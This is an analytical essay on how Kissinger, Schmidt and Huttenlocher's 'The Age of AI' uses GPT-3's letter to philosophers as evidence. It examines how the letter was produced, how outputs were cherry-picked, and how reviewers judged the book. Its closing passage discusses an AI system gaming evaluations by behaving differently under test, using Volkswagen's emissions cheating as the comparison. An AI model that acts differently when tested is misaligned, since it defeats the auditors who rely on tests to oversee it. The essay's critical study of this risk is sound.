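# GPT-3 as an Example in "The Age of AI" by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher

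## The book, GPT-3 and the letter to the philosophers

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* (2021), by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, argues that artificial intelligence is changing how people come to know the world and how they see themselves, and compares this change with the Enlightenment. Its first chapter offers three AI systems as early evidence. One is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in May 2020. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word, which allows it to write. As an example of this writing, the book reprints a letter that GPT-3 produced in reply to a group of philosophers.

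Kissinger (1923–2023) taught history and government at Harvard before serving Presidents Nixon and Ford as National Security Advisor and Secretary of State. Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011. Huttenlocher, a computer scientist, became the first dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing.

Kissinger came to AI late and partly by accident. In an interview with Newsweek about the book, he recalled almost skipping a session on AI at a conference some five years earlier, until Schmidt persuaded him to stay. At their first meeting, Kissinger had told Schmidt that Google was "a threat to civilization as I understand it", according to the introduction to the authors' 2021 conversation *Does Artificial Intelligence Herald a New Era in Human History?*. In 2018 Kissinger published an essay in The Atlantic, "How the Enlightenment Ends", whose title already expresses the book's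 central worry. The book grew out of talks among all three. Huttenlocher told Newsweek that they met every Sunday during the pandemic for two hours or more.

The book has seven chapters. The first is "Where We Are". The second covers the history of technology and human thought, and the third covers the history of AI since Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether a questioner could tell it from a human in conversation. The next three cover global network platforms, security and world order, and human identity, and the last covers the future.

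The first of their three examples is AlphaZero, a chess program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Its developers gave it the rules of the game but no human moves to learn from. In a passage that the consultancy Ensemble Consulting Group quotes in its review, the authors write that AlphaZero became the best chess program in the world after four hours of playing against itself, and that it would sacrifice pieces people consider indispensable, including the queen. The second example is halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found using a model trained on two thousand molecules. They had the model search a library of 61,000 molecules for one that it predicted would kill bacteria, differ from existing antibiotics and be non-toxic. Only one molecule met all the conditions, and it killed strains that had resisted every known antibiotic.

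GPT-3 is the book's third example. Anyone can check the chess program and the antibiotic by results outside the software, such as a game won or bacteria killed. With GPT-3, the reader has only a page of text to judge, so it matters a lot how that text was produced.

### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 only continues text. In Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (September 2020), Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, compared it to a vastly larger version of a phone's autocomplete.

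To build it, OpenAI collected hundreds of billions of words: a large part of the web, a great many books and the whole of the English Wikipedia. During training, the network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure compares that forecast with the word that did come next. If the network gave the true word a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. After each batch of guesses the procedure nudges the network's parameters, the numerical strengths of the connections between its units, in whatever direction would have made the error smaller. (Strictly, GPT-3 predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

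GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and the two models differ little except in size. Both are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer builds a representation of every word in the text so far and learns how much weight to give each one when predicting the next. Because of its size, GPT-3 could often do a new task from an instruction and a few examples, whereas earlier models usually needed fine-tuning, a further round of training on many examples of the task.

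Those instructions and examples go into the prompt, the text that a person gives the model to continue. From the prompt the network computes a probability for every possible next word. The software draws one word at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats the loop until the continuation is long enough. The probability of any particular continuation is thus a product with one factor for each word:

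P(w₁, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink fast. If every word in a twenty-word sentence had a probability of one half, that exact sentence would turn up about once in a million runs. So the same prompt yields a different text each time, unless the user lowers a setting called the temperature until the software nearly always picks the most likely word. The texts can differ in what they claim as well as in phrasing, and no step in the process checks whether a claim is true. Suppose a prompt ends by asking whether GPT-3 understands anything, and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 60 percent and "No" 40 percent. Four runs in ten will then open with a denial, and the rest of the answer will tend to defend it, because every later word depends on the earlier ones.

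The prompt also determines who appears to be speaking. Amanda Askell, then a research scientist at OpenAI, gave an example in Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues' *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short essays by nine philosophers that the news site Daily Nous published in July 2020. GPT-3 will continue as Sarah and praise science if the prompt introduces a Sarah who likes science, but it will continue as Bob and criticize science if the prompt introduces a Bob who thinks science is nonsense. People who wanted to interview the model itself used the same method. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the prompt introduced a conversation between the host and "the artificial intelligence known as GPT-3" and gave the number of parameters and the size of the training text. The prompt had to supply these details because OpenAI had assembled the training text before GPT-3 existed, so the text could not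 describe how OpenAI trained the model.

GPT-3 is now a historical system. The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

### The letter

The nine essays on Daily Nous discussed consciousness, understanding, bias, free speech, art and other subjects. Readers with access to GPT-3 soon had it answer the philosophers, and Daily Nous updated the page with extracts from several of the answers. The letter in *The Age of AI* is part of this exchange.

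In Ensemble Consulting Group's reproduction of the example, the prompt consisted of a set of philosophical commentaries on GPT-3's abilities and an opening line written by a person. In that line, the writer greets the "human philosophers" and mentions having read their comments "with great interest". GPT-3 generated everything after it.

The writer begins the continuation by calling the questions important and saying it is happy that the philosophers take it seriously. It describes itself as a trained language model, of the kind that search engines use to rank web pages, rather than a mere "artilect" (a coinage for an artificial intellect) that produces insights by magic. It says its training material was "the collected works of the greatest human philosophers". It then answers three questions. It replies "Yes, I can" to whether a system like GPT-3 can understand anything at all, but no to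 whether such a system has a conscience or any sense of morality, and no to whether it is capable of independent thought.

The letter then promises a simple reason for the mismatch among these answers. It says GPT-3 lacks "these traits" because it is "a language model and not a reasoning machine like yourself", not because nobody trained it to have them. This does not explain the mismatch, because it addresses only the two denials and not the "yes" to understanding, which was the answer that most needed defending. If anything, it makes the "yes" harder to accept, since the reader must now suppose that something that cannot reason can understand.

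The account of the training is false. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and an encyclopedia, and the great philosophers could have made up only a small part of that text. But the sentence suits a letter to philosophers, because the model computes only what is likely to come next, and a compliment to philosophy is likely there.

The questions are also odd, because the letter presents them as the philosophers' own, yet none of the nine essays by Zimmermann and colleagues asks a question in those words. David Chalmers comes closest when he asks whether a purely verbal system without a body can "truly be said to understand". Several contributors discuss consciousness, but none asks about a conscience. The person who ran the model may have typed the questions into the prompt, or GPT-3 may have generated them.

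The prompt probably did not contain the whole symposium. GPT-3 could process at most 2,048 tokens at once, roughly 1,500 words, including its own output, and the nine essays run to several thousand words. Whoever prepared the prompt must have used extracts or a summary, so "I read your comments" was true of only part of them at best. That person also wrote the opening line, which set the form (a letter), the tone (polite and interested), the addressees and, most importantly, the speaker, an "I" with its own abilities and limitations who reads and takes an interest. GPT-3 kept up this human-written role with some skill.

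Kissinger and colleagues do not consider AI a reliable source about AI. Elsewhere in the book they write that AI has no self-awareness, and that developers cannot ask an AI "to characterize what it has learned". The letter illustrates the second point well, because its one specific statement about GPT-3's training data is wrong.

### Who ran the model, and how often

Millière was probably behind the letter. One of the extracts that Daily Nous posted is credited to him and resembles the letter in address and theme. The extract accuses "human philosophers" of the common mistake of treating all intelligent behaviour as reasoning, and the letter greets human philosophers and ends with the difference between a language model and a reasoning machine. The extract does not appear in the letter as Ensemble quotes it, so if the two come from one text, the quoted version is abridged.

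Two months after the symposium, Millière also described an essay very like the letter in Nautilus. He had used an online service built on GPT-3 to produce a philosophical essay "about GPT-3 itself", with little effort but with "some cherry-picking over several trials". Colleagues told him it could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate and earn a decent grade. That essay may be the letter, but this is uncertain, because Millière had by then prompted GPT-3 to write at least one other philosophical piece, on whether AI can be conscious. Shannon Vallor, one of the nine philosophers, complained in the symposium that GPT-3 had reversed its position in that piece every few sentences.

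Whoever it was, choosing among several outputs was normal practice. According to the note above the replies on Daily Nous, the person prompting GPT-3 "usually did this a few times and picked the best reply". Two of the philosophers in Zimmermann and colleagues did much the same. Askell describes one sample in her essay as cherry-picked, and Chalmers, who used GPT-3 to answer a reader's question in the comments, reports that it took two or three attempts to get answers he could endorse.

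Running a prompt several times makes a fluent result much more likely. Suppose one continuation in five is as fluent as the letter. Someone who runs the prompt five times then has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one that fluent (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and readers who see only that one will take it for the model's usual standard. The letter's reasoning is muddled, so if it was the best of several, the others were presumably worse, though the person choosing may have cared more about charm than logic.

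Selection can also determine which opinion the model appears to hold. Another user wrote a prompt introducing GPT-3's own rebuttal to people who believed it was conscious. Daily Nous posted one continuation, which said, "I am not self-aware. I am not conscious." Another continuation of the same prompt began by telling readers that their conjecture was correct and that the model was sentient. Neither text is better evidence of what GPT-3 "thinks", and a reader who saw only one would think the answer was more settled than it was. The same is true of the yes and the two noes in the letter.

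Ensemble Consulting Group's retelling of the example includes the commentaries, the opening line and the letter, but doesn't mention who ran the model or how many continuations that person threw away. Readers of this version will naturally take the letter for the answer GPT-3 gives when philosophers question it. It was one answer, probably out of several. This matters because "The Age of AI" also claims that GPT-3 meets Turing's standard, and the questioner in Turing's test sees every reply the machine gives.

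## What the authors conclude from GPT-3

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher base their arguments on what AI systems produce, an approach they take from Turing. In chapter 3, they explain that Turing judged machines by their behaviour because nobody can observe the inner life of another being.

The authors apply this standard to GPT-3 most plainly in *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, an essay published in The Wall Street Journal in November 2021, the same month as the book. They write that GPT-3 produces original text that "meets Alan Turing's standard" of behaviour indistinguishable from a person's, but they cite no experiment in which questioners tried to tell GPT-3 from a person. The rest of their argument depends only on GPT-3 writing well enough that people will use its text where they would otherwise have needed a person's. In chapter 6, the authors suggest that generative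 AI may do as well as people in some work usually considered creative, such as drafting documents and making advertisements.

They also expect much more from GPT-3's successors. In Chapter 3, they mention a newer Chinese model with ten times as many parameters. They estimate that a human brain still has 10,000 times as many synapses as that model has parameters, and write that doubling every two years could close the gap in less than a decade. This is wrong, because a factor of 10,000 takes a little over thirteen doublings, or about 27 years at that rate. In the same passage they predict a millionfold increase in fifteen to twenty years, which would close the gap in ten to thirteen. They add that scale does not translate directly into intelligence.

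### A third way of knowing

In chapter 1 the authors call AlphaZero's victory, halicin's discovery and GPT-3's humanlike text "mere first steps" towards revealing parts of reality that people had not perceived. Halicin is the best example, because even after the discovery nobody could explain precisely why it worked. Kissinger returned to the point at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, where he said that AI begins "with the end of the process". He told TIME in *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade* that in the world he grew up in, each piece of evidence supported the others, whereas AI gives a correct conclusion and "you don't know why".

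The book's largest claim about knowledge, made in chapter 6, is that AI "adds a third" way of knowing the world to faith and reason. People who reason to a conclusion can give the grounds for it, while those who accept one on faith trust an authority. A chemist who accepts the model's molecule has no chain of reasons to follow but can test the molecule on bacteria, and faith usually doesn't allow such a test.

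The authors admit that people have been in a similar position before. Alexander Fleming found that a mould killed bacteria before anyone had a concept of an antibiotic or understood how penicillin worked, and a field of research followed. The authors use this to illustrate what AI may do for science. But it also shows that people can discover something without a machine before they can explain it, and that they may explain it later. To count as a third way of knowing, AI would have to produce many results that people never explain, and the authors say only that it may.

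GPT-3 adds little support for the authors' claim that AI uncovers hidden aspects of reality. In their 2021 Wall Street Journal essay, they cite its "composition" alongside the chess program and the antibiotic as evidence, but they don't identify anything GPT-3's text revealed about the world.

The authors draw support from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that the human mind arranges what the senses deliver in space and time and connects events as causes and effects. People can therefore know things only as they appear to the human mind. They cannot know what Kant called the thing-in-itself, meaning a thing as it is apart from those appearances. In chapter 2 the authors write that for two hundred years this distinction "hardly seemed to matter", because humans had no other access to reality and whatever lay beyond the mind's limits would presumably stay hidden.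 They argue that AI is beginning to offer another means of access.

Taken literally, this goes further than Kant allows. The halicin model learned from measurements that chemists had made with their own instruments and sorted into their own categories, and for Kant all of that belongs to appearances. Finding a new pattern in such data reveals more about appearances but brings us no closer to the thing-in-itself. Kant's view does leave room for the more modest claim that a system built differently from a human mind may notice patterns that a human mind would miss. The authors do not settle which claim they mean. In chapter 7 they ask whether humans and AI approach one reality from different standpoints or perceive two realities that partly overlap. Marc Rotenberg, in his review "Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, objects that Kant also urged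 people to use their own understanding.

### Who counts as an author

The authors discuss authorship mostly by asking questions. In chapter 6 they imagine someone instructing an AI to scan a century of music or television and produce a hit, and they ask whether the AI would "create or merely assemble". They also ask how writers, actors and artists will then see themselves. In the 2021 essay they ask whether an AI that wrote the year's best screenplay should win the Oscar, and whether one that conducted the year's most consequential diplomatic negotiation should win the Nobel Peace Prize, or whether the human inventors should get the prizes instead. They also ask whether "creative" is the right word for what machines do.

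The authors answer none of these questions, but by asking them they assume that the machine's work could be good enough to win. Anyone who accepts this must decide whether a prize honours the finished work or the person who made it. While only people wrote screenplays, juries had little reason to separate the two. The authors also don't mention the person who writes the prompt and picks the output as a candidate for the Oscar. Someone in that role had a large part in the letter to the philosophers.

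They come closer to taking a position in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By then they were less concerned with who deserves credit for a text than with whether to trust it. ChatGPT gave answers without indicating their origin and "without an identifiable author", so readers would find it harder to sense a bias than they would with a person. The authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology. All six looked plausible, but only one title was real, and its date was wrong. Unlike a scholar, ChatGPT had no reputation to lose by inventing the other five.

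### "Who are we?"

The authors base their argument about identity on the premise that, since the Enlightenment, people have treated reason as humanity's defining attribute, and that Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" was the maxim of the age. In chapter 1 they ask, "If AI 'thinks,' or approximates thinking, who are we?"

Descartes offered "I think, therefore I am" as proof that he existed. A thinking machine leaves that proof intact but weakens the habit of setting humans above everything else because they reason, and this habit is the authors' real subject. Their argument doesn't require GPT-3 to be conscious. In chapter 6 they accept that generating certain material does not by itself show humanlike sophistication. They need only the fact that the results often equal or surpass what only people could produce before, because people are used to "a monopoly on complex intelligence" and will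 notice losing it.

Chapter 6 also contains an argument about meaning that would hold even if machines did not resemble people. The authors write that individuals usually find meaning in acting autonomously and in being able to explain what happens to them by reference to actions and principles. If a bank lets an AI system decide who gets a loan, and the system is more accurate and less biased than the loan officers were, society benefits. But a rejected applicant gets no reason grounded in human experience, and so has nothing to dispute and doesn't know what to do differently next time. Those who understand AI may find such a world intelligible, but the authors expect that most people will not, and that they will lose some of their sense of autonomy as a result.

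This is the most persuasive part of the case, because better AI would not remove the problem. The authors concede that individuals have long faced large systems and opaque decisions, but they see something new in the scale of AI and in decisions that come from a nonhuman intelligence. Language models complicate the argument. Unlike a loan-scoring program, GPT-3 will give reasons in good prose whenever someone asks for them, but these may not be the real reasons. The letter's "simple reason" for its mismatched answers, for example, explained nothing.

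The authors also apply the question to private life. The 2021 essay describes a child who comes to regard an AI assistant as a friend, and a nursing-home resident whose family might visit less because an AI keeps her company.

### The authors' qualifications

In chapter 1 the authors also write that AI has no self-awareness, intention, motivation, morality or emotion, and that it sometimes makes errors "even a child would avoid". In chapter 3 they add that AI applies its method and returns a result but cannot reflect on what it finds the way people who lived through war did when they produced the *Iliad* and Picasso's *Guernica*. *The Metamorphosis*, their August 2019 article in The Atlantic, had already called it "out of order" to ascribe human qualities to AI.

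Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher are not wholly consistent about whether AI is aware. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had decided not to explore whether such systems are conscious, but they deny outright in the book that AI is aware. In chapter 7, they also call some of AI's achievements signs of "another experience of reality by another sophisticated entity". A system without awareness can't experience anything in the ordinary sense, so they probably mean only that it processes data in its own way.

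They also maintain that people remain in charge. They write in the preface that "humans still control" the future, and chapter 3 gives three technical reasons. Code limits what an AI can do, which is why AlphaZero never moved a pawn backwards. Training gives the AI one thing to optimize, so the halicin model could not have decided to look for a cancer drug. And an AI can process only the kinds of input its designers built it to handle.

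These limits fit the chess program and the antibiotic model much better than they fit GPT-3. The rules of chess forbid most moves, but GPT-3 can output any words, and its single objective turned out to cover many tasks. In 2023 the authors wrote that generative AI has capabilities unknown even to its inventors. That is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that an AI can do only what its programmers put there.

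In the 2021 essay, the authors say that AI's advance is inevitable and only its destination is still open, so the control they describe does not include stopping it. They propose a government commission, with members from medicine, philosophy, history and many other fields, to help shape AI with human values.

### The printing press and the Enlightenment

Kissinger first made the historical comparison alone, two years before GPT-3 existed. In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, June 2018), he named the printing press as the technology that had most altered modern history. He argued that it allowed the search for empirical knowledge to replace religious doctrine, and that the Age of Reason gradually replaced an Age of Religion. In his view, the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread, whereas today the technology has come first and is still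 "in search of a guiding philosophy".

In their 2019 essay, the three authors do not mention the printing press. They call the transition from the medieval to the modern world the nearest parallel to AI, but say even this is no real precedent, because no earlier machine had helped or surpassed people in mental labour in this way. They write that Kant traced truth to how the structure of the mind shapes what people observe, and they describe AI's truth as more contingent because it changes as the system takes in data.

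The book repeats the comparison with the printing press. In chapter 6 the authors predict a shift in human experience greater than any since movable type, nearly six centuries ago, and in chapter 7 they call for a philosopher to make sense of it: "The AI age needs its own Descartes, its own Kant". In chapter 7 they also write that the press "engendered new philosophical insights" and then spread them, whereas in 2018 Kissinger had put the insights first.

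The change matters because it removes much of the contrast with AI. Gutenberg printed his Bible in 1455. Descartes published his maxim nearly two centuries later, in 1637, and Kant published the *Critique of Pure Reason* more than three centuries later, in 1781. If the technology gave rise to the philosophy, it is unsurprising that a few years of AI have not produced a Descartes. The authors' best reply is Kissinger's remark to TIME that the move from a religious to a rational view of the world happened slowly and that "this will be faster". If so, society cannot wait two centuries for someone to explain it.

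Kissinger gave TIME another version of the contrast. He said Galileo and other pioneers had to test their ideas against a prevailing philosophy based on faith. Today, in his view, no philosophy dominates, and technologists "can run wild" because nobody makes them fit their inventions into a larger picture. In this version, AI lacks an established philosophy to test ideas against, and even a new Kant would not supply one immediately.

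### From ChatGPT to *Genesis*

After ChatGPT appeared, the authors sharpened the comparison in their 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, arguing that AI reverses what the printing press did. Printing multiplied human thought by letting more people read one another's work and respond with their own, whereas generative AI distils it, drawing on billions of items of text to give one reader a single answer of a few hundred words.

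They also contrast generative AI with Enlightenment science in how people come to trust what they know. Enlightenment science advanced step by step, and others could repeat each experiment and teach the result. Generative AI "start[s] at the other end", with an answer whose sources and reasons nobody can fully trace. The authors say it adds to human knowledge but not to human understanding.

The contrast conflates checking whether an answer is true with following the reasoning that led to it. ChatGPT didn't let the authors follow its reasoning, but they could still check its answers, and did so when they found that five of their six references did not exist. Their worry is better founded where checking is slow or expensive, or where readers don't bother to check because the text sounds authoritative. The essay warns of this habit, which it calls automation bias.

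The authors also asked ChatGPT about its own abilities, although they express doubts in their book about AI as a source on itself. Its first reply was that it could not make predictions or forecasts. Its next was that it could give probabilistic judgments, such as how likely a type of weather is, which is a weather forecast. The authors print both replies without mentioning the contradiction. The letter to the philosophers had a similar flaw.

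*The Age of AI* says that AI adds a third way of knowing, but in 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote more cautiously that one "may emerge". They had also become more worried about it, and feared that an apparently all-knowing machine might revive "mystic religiosity" and obedience to an authority whose reasoning its followers cannot examine.

That fear is stronger in Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2024), which came out a year after Kissinger's death, with Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, in Huttenlocher's place. The authors still compare AI to the printing press, and also to nuclear power, according to American Diplomacy's review of the book, *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit* (2025). In the 2021 book, AI was to take humanity beyond the Age of Reason, but here they warn that it might bring "a return to a premodern acceptance of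 unexplained authority", a line quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Genesis* (2024). They also write, in a passage that Princeton University (2024) quoted when announcing a talk by Schmidt, that people will have to decide whether AI may become "an intermediary between humans and reality". This is less hopeful than the alternative access to reality described in the 2021 book, because an intermediary can hide things as well as reveal them.

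*Genesis* also gives a weaker assurance about control. According to The Washington Times (2024), it tells humanity to start preparing to no longer be in charge of the Earth. The passages that the lawyer Ralph Losey (2025) quotes in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* are more mixed. The authors want humans to keep "the power of conscious choice", yet believe that in diplomacy and defence only AI can successfully manage some of AI's risks.

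The question about identity also changed, from "who are we?" in 2021 to "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" in *Genesis*. The authors prefer that the machines become more like humans, and they want people to build an understanding of human nature into them. They also ask for a definition of dignity, which Losey connects with Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as means. One purpose would be to help people recognize whether a future AI had itself become "a being of dignity".

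## How reviewers judged the book

Most of the prominent reviews of *The Age of AI* appeared in November and December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, when few readers had used a language model. Several reviewers did not mention GPT-3. An early review in Publishers Weekly, *The Age of A.I.* (2021), criticized the book for relying on familiar examples, and named only the chess program and the antibiotic. The two reviewers who wrote the most about GPT-3 were among the book's harsher critics.

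### The favourable reviews

*Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt take on AI* (2021), an anonymous review in The Economist, does not mention GPT-3. The reviewer introduces the book through halicin and accepts the authors' view of what that discovery revealed. He or she praises the history of reason as "an engaging romp" and finds the most substance in the discussion of international security, where AI makes rivals harder to predict and conflicts harder to limit. The reviewer thinks much less of the chapter on technology companies. The authors seem wary of offending any business or government, the reviewer writes, and never discuss the camps where China's rulers, with the help of technology, have imprisoned many Uyghurs.

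Major Donald Williams Jr. of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for the Air and Space Power Journal, also passes over GPT-3. He liked the book's claim that AI changes how people see themselves as well as how they work, and its insistence that AI will remain under human control. He was less convinced by its use of history. The book goes back to ancient Greece and Rome and the rise of monotheism to show that people have explained reality in different ways before. Williams replies that this does not settle whether AI differs from earlier inventions that changed human behaviour, such as automatic weapons. But automatic weapons are an easy case for the book to answer, because they changed how people fight, not how people find out what is true. Another reviewer raised a harder case, the telescope.

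Of these three reviewers, only the Harvard professor Joseph Nye discusses GPT-3. In *Our AI Odyssey*, a review for the commentary site Project Syndicate, Nye (2021) repeats almost word for word the book's claim that GPT-3's texts meet Turing's standard. "I know this from experience," he adds. He typed in a few words, and in less than a minute GPT-3 produced a plausible but false news story about him.

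This was not Turing's test, because Nye asked the machine no questions and had no person's answers to compare with its own. He knew immediately that the story was false because it was about him, but a stranger would not have known. His anecdote is better evidence for the narrower claim that GPT-3 could write a false story that readers could not easily detect. Nye also writes that GPT-3 "scoured the internet", but it only continued the text he gave it and did not search the internet.

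Nye cares more about what GPT-3 could do to an election than about what it means for the Enlightenment. He asks what would happen if ordinary internet users could flood political debate with such stories in the last days before a vote. Kissinger and colleagues touch on the same danger when they write that generative systems, without checks, will likely "blur the line between reality and fantasy".

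### Roose's experiment

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, had read dozens of books about AI and found this one "a fairly forgettable entry in the genre". He pasted the first several paragraphs of his review, *A Robot Wrote This Book Review* (The New York Times, November 2021), into Sudowrite, a writing tool built on GPT-3, and asked it to finish.

Sudowrite's first attempt was repetitive, beginning with "a book on a nook, which is a book on a book". Language models of that period often got stuck this way because each repetition of a phrase made another more likely. A few tries later, Sudowrite produced a bare list of companies that started with Google and Facebook. Within minutes, it was writing what Roose called "impressively cogent paragraphs of analysis", some of them better than he thought he could have managed. The version he printed calls the book "bold" and predicts that it will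 become "the go-to guide" to AI.

Roose's experiment partly supports the authors' claim. OpenAI had not built GPT-3 to review books, yet from a few paragraphs the model reproduced the form and style of a review, and a professional writer admired the prose. If the authors claim only that machines now produce text that people would once have had to write, the experiment is a fair example.

But OpenAI introduced GPT-3 eighteen months before the book came out, so the model had little to draw on besides the title, the authors' names and Roose's own remarks. Roose says it was right about the book's broad scope, which is a safe guess for a general book on AI by a former Secretary of State. The model got a more specific point wrong, writing that the authors caution that humanity will need "many years" to create a system as powerful as it deserves. Kissinger and colleagues actually write that the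 AI revolution "will occur more quickly than most humans expect".

If the paragraphs that Roose pasted in included the one where he calls the book forgettable, the praise GPT-3 generated contradicted the text it was continuing. Roose used GPT-3 again to finish his last sentence. After several paragraphs of criticism, he wrote "it makes me wish that", and GPT-3 completed the sentence with a wish for a more technical survey by people who work in the industry. This conflicts with the earlier generated text, which recommended the book as the definitive guide, and neither passage is a judgement of the book.

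The failed attempts count against the claim about Turing's standard, because a questioner who received the loop or the list of companies would have known that a machine wrote it. Roose discarded these attempts, as GPT-3 users usually did, but he described them to his readers and quoted from both. His experiment is therefore better evidence than the letter to the philosophers, although it is still one person's trial and he doesn't say exactly how many attempts he made.

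Roose also made clear which paragraphs the AI had written. A freelance critic for the same newspaper later used AI in a review without noticing that it had copied material from a Guardian review of the same book. Leith writes in *Why LLMs Ruin Everything* that The New York Times cut ties with the critic. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher ask whether an AI creates or merely assembles, and in this case the question was partly easy to answer because some of the wording came from another critic.

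Roose thought the book was a useful summary for beginners but shallow in places, and wrote that it "does not advance the ball much". He credited the authors with avoiding what he calls AI fatalism, the belief that AI is part of an inevitable future that people are powerless to change. He also agreed with them that the AI already used in social media feeds and ride-hailing apps is a much nearer danger than killer robots.

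### Henwood and the Guardian's article

Doug Henwood thought Kissinger and Schmidt largely took the claims of AI's promoters as fact. In The Nation's *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, published in late December 2021, he writes that they and Huttenlocher "make a great deal" out of GPT-3. In response, he cites an opinion article that GPT-3 wrote for The Guardian. He concedes that the prose was credible but points out that editors assembled it from "the best parts" of eight attempts. He adds that GPT-3's answers to simple questions are often silly, wrong or even racist, and that public demonstrations seldom include them.

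Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who commissioned the article, described how it was made to the trade publication Press Gazette a few days after it appeared (Tobitt, 2020, *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*). She worked with Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley. Their prompt asked for 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI and supplied an introduction containing the line "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans." Porr generated eight articles because GPT-3's quality varied, and Fontanella-Khan combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. People therefore chose both the article's thesis and which generated passages to use.

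Combining passages gives an editor far more freedom than choosing one output, which is probably all that happened with the letter to the philosophers. If each of the eight drafts had five interchangeable paragraphs, an editor who could take each paragraph from any draft would have 8⁵, or 32,768, possible articles instead of eight. The editor would also have to make the paragraphs fit together, so the finished article is weak evidence of whether GPT-3 could sustain an argument for 500 words.

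Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that newspapers edit human writers in the same way. This defence is only partly fair, because an editor doesn't normally ask a columnist for eight columns and merge them. Fontanella-Khan also said the piece was representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be", which is a reasonable defence if readers know they are looking at the best. Charlie Beckett, who leads a project on journalism and AI at the London School of Economics, thought it odd that The Guardian explained the human role only at the end, and said he would have liked to see the raw outputs.

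Henwood's complaint about demonstrations partly applies to the book. Kissinger and colleagues admit that AI sometimes produces "utterly nonsensical" results. But the sample of GPT-3's writing they chose to print is fluent, and readers can't tell from the letter how often GPT-3 wrote something like Roose's list of companies.

Henwood also doubted the technology itself. He had followed AI for a couple of decades, and in his experience a handful of successes always raised hopes of a vast payoff that never quite arrived. That was a poor forecast, as OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a year later. He preferred to see GPT-3 as a tool, and cited Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who consider it no more intelligent than an old typewriter. He worried about a danger the computer scientist Jonathan Bennett had described, that people will become convinced AI has superhuman powers and give it reasoning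 tasks it can't perform. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher came to have a similar worry in 2023.

### Rotenberg's objections

Marc Rotenberg gives GPT-3 one sentence in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, calling its text "surprisingly humanlike". He criticizes the book's larger argument as technological determinism, the view that a technology's advance is inevitable and that society must adapt to it. As evidence, he quotes the book's warning that people who oppose AI's development "merely cede the future" to others with more courage, and its statement that once AI outperforms people at a task, failing to use it "may appear increasingly as perverse or even negligent".

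Rotenberg shortens the second quotation. The authors wrote of failing to apply AI "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", and he leaves out the quoted words. Henwood includes them, although he agrees with Rotenberg about the passage. The words matter because a hospital whose doctors consulted a diagnostic program and then decided for themselves would meet the authors' standard. Rotenberg makes a similar cut when he accuses them of playing down bias. He quotes their remark that bias besets all aspects of society but omits their statement, in the same sentence, that it "merits a serious response".

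Rotenberg also writes that the authors want people to accept an AI's refusal of credit or a job interview without explanation. The book does not support this. Kissinger and colleagues write, "Explanations supply meaning," and call the feeling of facing an unexplained decision "Kafkaesque". Rotenberg could more accurately have said that they offer no remedy. They leave it to societies and their leaders to decide when people should learn that they are dealing with AI, and what powers people should have when they do.

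Rotenberg's charge of determinism is harder to dismiss. Roose praised the authors for avoiding fatalism, which is very close to determinism, but both reviewers could find support in the book, because the authors treat AI's advance as settled and its use as open. They write that humanity can confine AI, partner with it or defer to it, but also that delegating critical military decisions to machines "may grow inevitable", and that people who try to live without AI may find its reach "all but inescapable".

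Their reason is competition. They ask what company would forgo a capability that a rival has already used, and conclude that limits on AI will have to apply to a whole society or internationally. This is the book's best reply to Rotenberg because it is an argument about incentives rather than fate, and people can change incentives by agreeing on rules. But they apply the same reasoning to countries when they warn about ceding the future, and a government will be slow to accept limits if it believes that warning.

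Kissinger and colleagues rely mainly on testing to keep AI under control in practice. They point out that people are opaque too, since athletes and artists often can't explain what they learned or how, and that societies have coped with this through professional certification, regulations and laws. They suggest the same for AI, with developers having to demonstrate a system's reliability before anyone uses it and trained auditors monitoring compliance. The comparison leaves out the important fact that a patient can ask a certified doctor for reasons.

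Rotenberg objects that a clever system could cheat on a test. Volkswagen's cars met emissions rules only while they were being tested. *The Age of AI* partly answers this objection by arguing that a self-driving car that has learned to stop at red lights cannot suddenly start running them, because its algorithm no longer changes once training is over. But a fixed program can still contain an instruction to behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's did. Freezing an algorithm prevents it from learning new behaviour after the test, but not from behaving in ways the test failed to reveal.

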